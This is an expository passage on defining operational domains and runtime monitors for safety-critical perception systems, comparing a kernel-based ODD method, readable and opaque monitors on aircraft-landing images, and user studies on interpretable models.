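If-then rules with one threshold per measurement describe boxes, and some reliable regions are not box-shaped. Suppose the detector can find distant people only in bright light, so that the reliable region is a triangle on a chart of distance against darkness. The largest box inside the triangle covers half of it. With k rules, the best possible coverage is k/(k + 1), so 90% coverage takes nine rules and 99% takes 99. An engineer who recognised the pattern could replace them all with one condition on the sum of the two measurements, suitably scaled. Otherwise, the team has to accept lower coverage, use more rules, or choose another kind of boundary.

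Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose such a boundary. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), build the ODD from recorded conditions. Each record i gives any new condition x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the record and falls smoothly towards 0 with distance. The affinities combine as

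α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

Two records with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 have a combined affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. The team uses fresh records to set the threshold so that the probability of wrongly excluding a new valid record is no higher than a chosen limit. If someone supplies examples of forbidden conditions, the method reduces the influence of nearby records until those examples fall outside the ODD.

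Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial regions with 1,000 records each, comparing it with standard statistical estimators and with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records. Overlap is the area shared by the true and estimated regions divided by the total area they cover. The ranking score, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a method ranks points inside the region above those outside. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

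| True region | Kernel method: overlap | Convex hull: overlap | Kernel method: ranking | Best standard estimator: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 | 0.970 | 0.986 |

The kernel method clearly beat the hull on the discs and the band but never had the best ranking score. Christensen and colleagues claim only that it is competitive with the standard estimators, and they value it for properties that matter in an assurance case. For example, the same records produce the same region in any order.

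Another test used 622,110 recorded states from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, leaving out one zone in which two aircraft are about to pass each other with little vertical separation. The convex hull wrongly included 55% of test points from that zone. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of forbidden states. But at the calibrated threshold, the full kernel region covered only 59% of the test points inside the system's known ODD, because the recorded flights never visited large parts of that domain.

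The method did worst with five measurements, where it accepted 86% of the points outside the true region at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The calibrated threshold largely solved this. It excluded at least 93% of outside points in tests on three regions, including the one with five measurements.

Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors of unfamiliar conditions out of the comparison because a learned detector would itself need training, assurance and an ODD. This is a good reason to avoid unnecessary learned parts. But engineers also have to verify learned rules, so the same objection applies to them and doesn't establish how much opacity a team should accept.

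The kernel ODD is only partly transparent. A person can check the formula and look up the records nearest to a given condition, but nobody can read a region defined by 622,110 points. The researchers also warn that the ODD shows where data are plentiful, which does not mean that operation there is safe. If the records include many dusk images on which the detector fails, dusk will be inside the ODD. Rules learned from successes and failures address safety directly, though their boundaries are cruder.

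### Readable and opaque monitors on the same landing images

The aircraft-landing study by Dario and colleagues allows a partial comparison of readable and opaque monitors. Two of its monitors are readable. One checked the aircraft's position and angles against fixed limits for a normal approach, and the other checked four image properties, including brightness and saturation, against the ranges in the training data. The third monitor drew boxes around the values that the network's last layer produced for correct detections, and raised an alarm when new values fell outside them. Its logic is as simple as theirs, but a person can't interpret the values it checks.

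The published shares correspond to roughly these counts for 2,212 ordinary images, on which the network made about 447 errors:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Expected by chance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach limits | 102 | 92 | 352 |
| Image properties | 91 | 85 | 332 |
| Network's last layer | 88 | 47 | 146 |

The opaque monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random alarms at the same rate would have. The readable monitors were barely better than chance. All three check whether values fall inside fixed ranges, so this supports the idea that the loss of accuracy comes from which values are measured. However, nobody had fitted either readable monitor to the network's errors. The approach limits came from the landing system's design and the image ranges from the training set. Rules learned from the network's failures might have done better.

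The ranking changed on artificially degraded images. With the strongest random noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the check on image properties rejected every one. The opaque monitor caught only 6% of the errors, yet it raised alarms on 46% of the images that the network handled correctly. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the network's internals is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network. With moderate frosted-glass blur, however, neither monitor beat chance.

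Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the monitors in sequence, with the readable checks first. Their results for ordinary images support combining readable and opaque monitors. Adding the opaque monitor to the approach limits raised the share of images with a caught error from 4.6% to 7.4%, and the share with a false alarm from 15.9% to 20.3%. Adding the image properties instead caught as many errors but raised the false alarm share to 27.5%.

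### Why read a monitor that a team can test?

A team can test any monitor on fresh, labelled frames and calculate the binomial bound from the counts alone, whether or not anyone understands the monitor. In the invented case, the tests support a limit of 0.74% for the opaque monitor and 1.2% for the readable one, and understanding every rule would not change either number. I see no good answer to this objection for the conditions that the test represents, so the case for readability has to rest on what happens before the test and in conditions it doesn't represent.

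Reading a rule can reveal gaps in the calibration data. The delivery-vehicle rule accepts any image with enough brightness and contrast, so a reviewer can see that it would accept a sunny street covered in snow and check whether the data include one. A team with an opaque monitor can also discover that snow is missing by sorting its test frames by weather, but to learn what the monitor would do in snow, the team has to obtain such images and run the monitor on them.

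Readers can also notice conditions that predict failure for the wrong reason. Rudin cites a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which describes the equipment and not the patient. Tests on images from the same hospitals might not expose this, because the word would still predict the diagnosis there. A reader would immediately suspect a rule containing the word. But readers can also misjudge a rule. The fuzzy study's rule about overcast days seems odd, but it might be true of that detector.

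*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest example of readers predicting a model's errors beyond the data. The researchers needed apartments that their own pricing model would get badly wrong. They saw that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they expected it to overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Their sales data had no suitable apartment, so they invented this one, and no test on the recorded sales could have measured the model's error on it. They add that finding such cases would have been harder with an opaque model. The method relies on features that people understand, such as the number of bathrooms, and would not work with a feature labelled "neuron 139445".

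An ODD also needs readable conditions so that operators can plan ahead. A delivery company can plan tomorrow's routes from the weather forecast and the time of sunset, but a monitor that uses the network's internal activity produces no output until the camera is running. This is a strong argument for a readable ODD but a weaker one for a readable monitor, because a vehicle can check the ODD with readable rules and run an opaque monitor while inside it, much as in the landing study.

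### Experiments with readers

All these benefits depend on people reading rules well. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) reports that people answered questions about unordered sets of if-then rules faster and more accurately than questions about ordered lists. In an ordered list, a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do, so the reader has to keep track of them. The experiment measured comprehension but did not test whether readers could spot a bad rule.

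Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model, even though following the model would have improved their estimates.

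The invented apartment with three bathrooms was used to test whether people corrected a large mistake by the model. In the first two experiments, those who saw the coefficients corrected it less than those who did not. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model if they were not warned. Among those who were warned, transparency made no significant difference, and they corrected the mistake more overall.

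This suggests that a short alarm such as "too dark for the camera" may help someone supervising a vehicle more than a display of the monitor's rules would. But the warning in the experiment appeared only on unusual apartments, so it was never a false alarm. In the invented monitoring case, 490 of the readable monitor's 590 alarms are false, and people may learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

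The results are weaker evidence about how a safety engineer would review a rule set before deployment. The engineer has more time and training than the participants, and judges the rules themselves instead of individual predictions. Neither study tested safety engineers or used the rules of a runtime monitor, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts, or people reading rule lists, might behave differently.

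Researchers could directly test whether readable rules help engineers find flaws by planting known ones in a monitor, such as a spurious condition or an untested combination of weather and light. Half of the engineers would get the rules and the test results, and the other half would get only the test results. If readable rules raised the share of engineers who found a flaw from 40% to 60%, a study with about 100 engineers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
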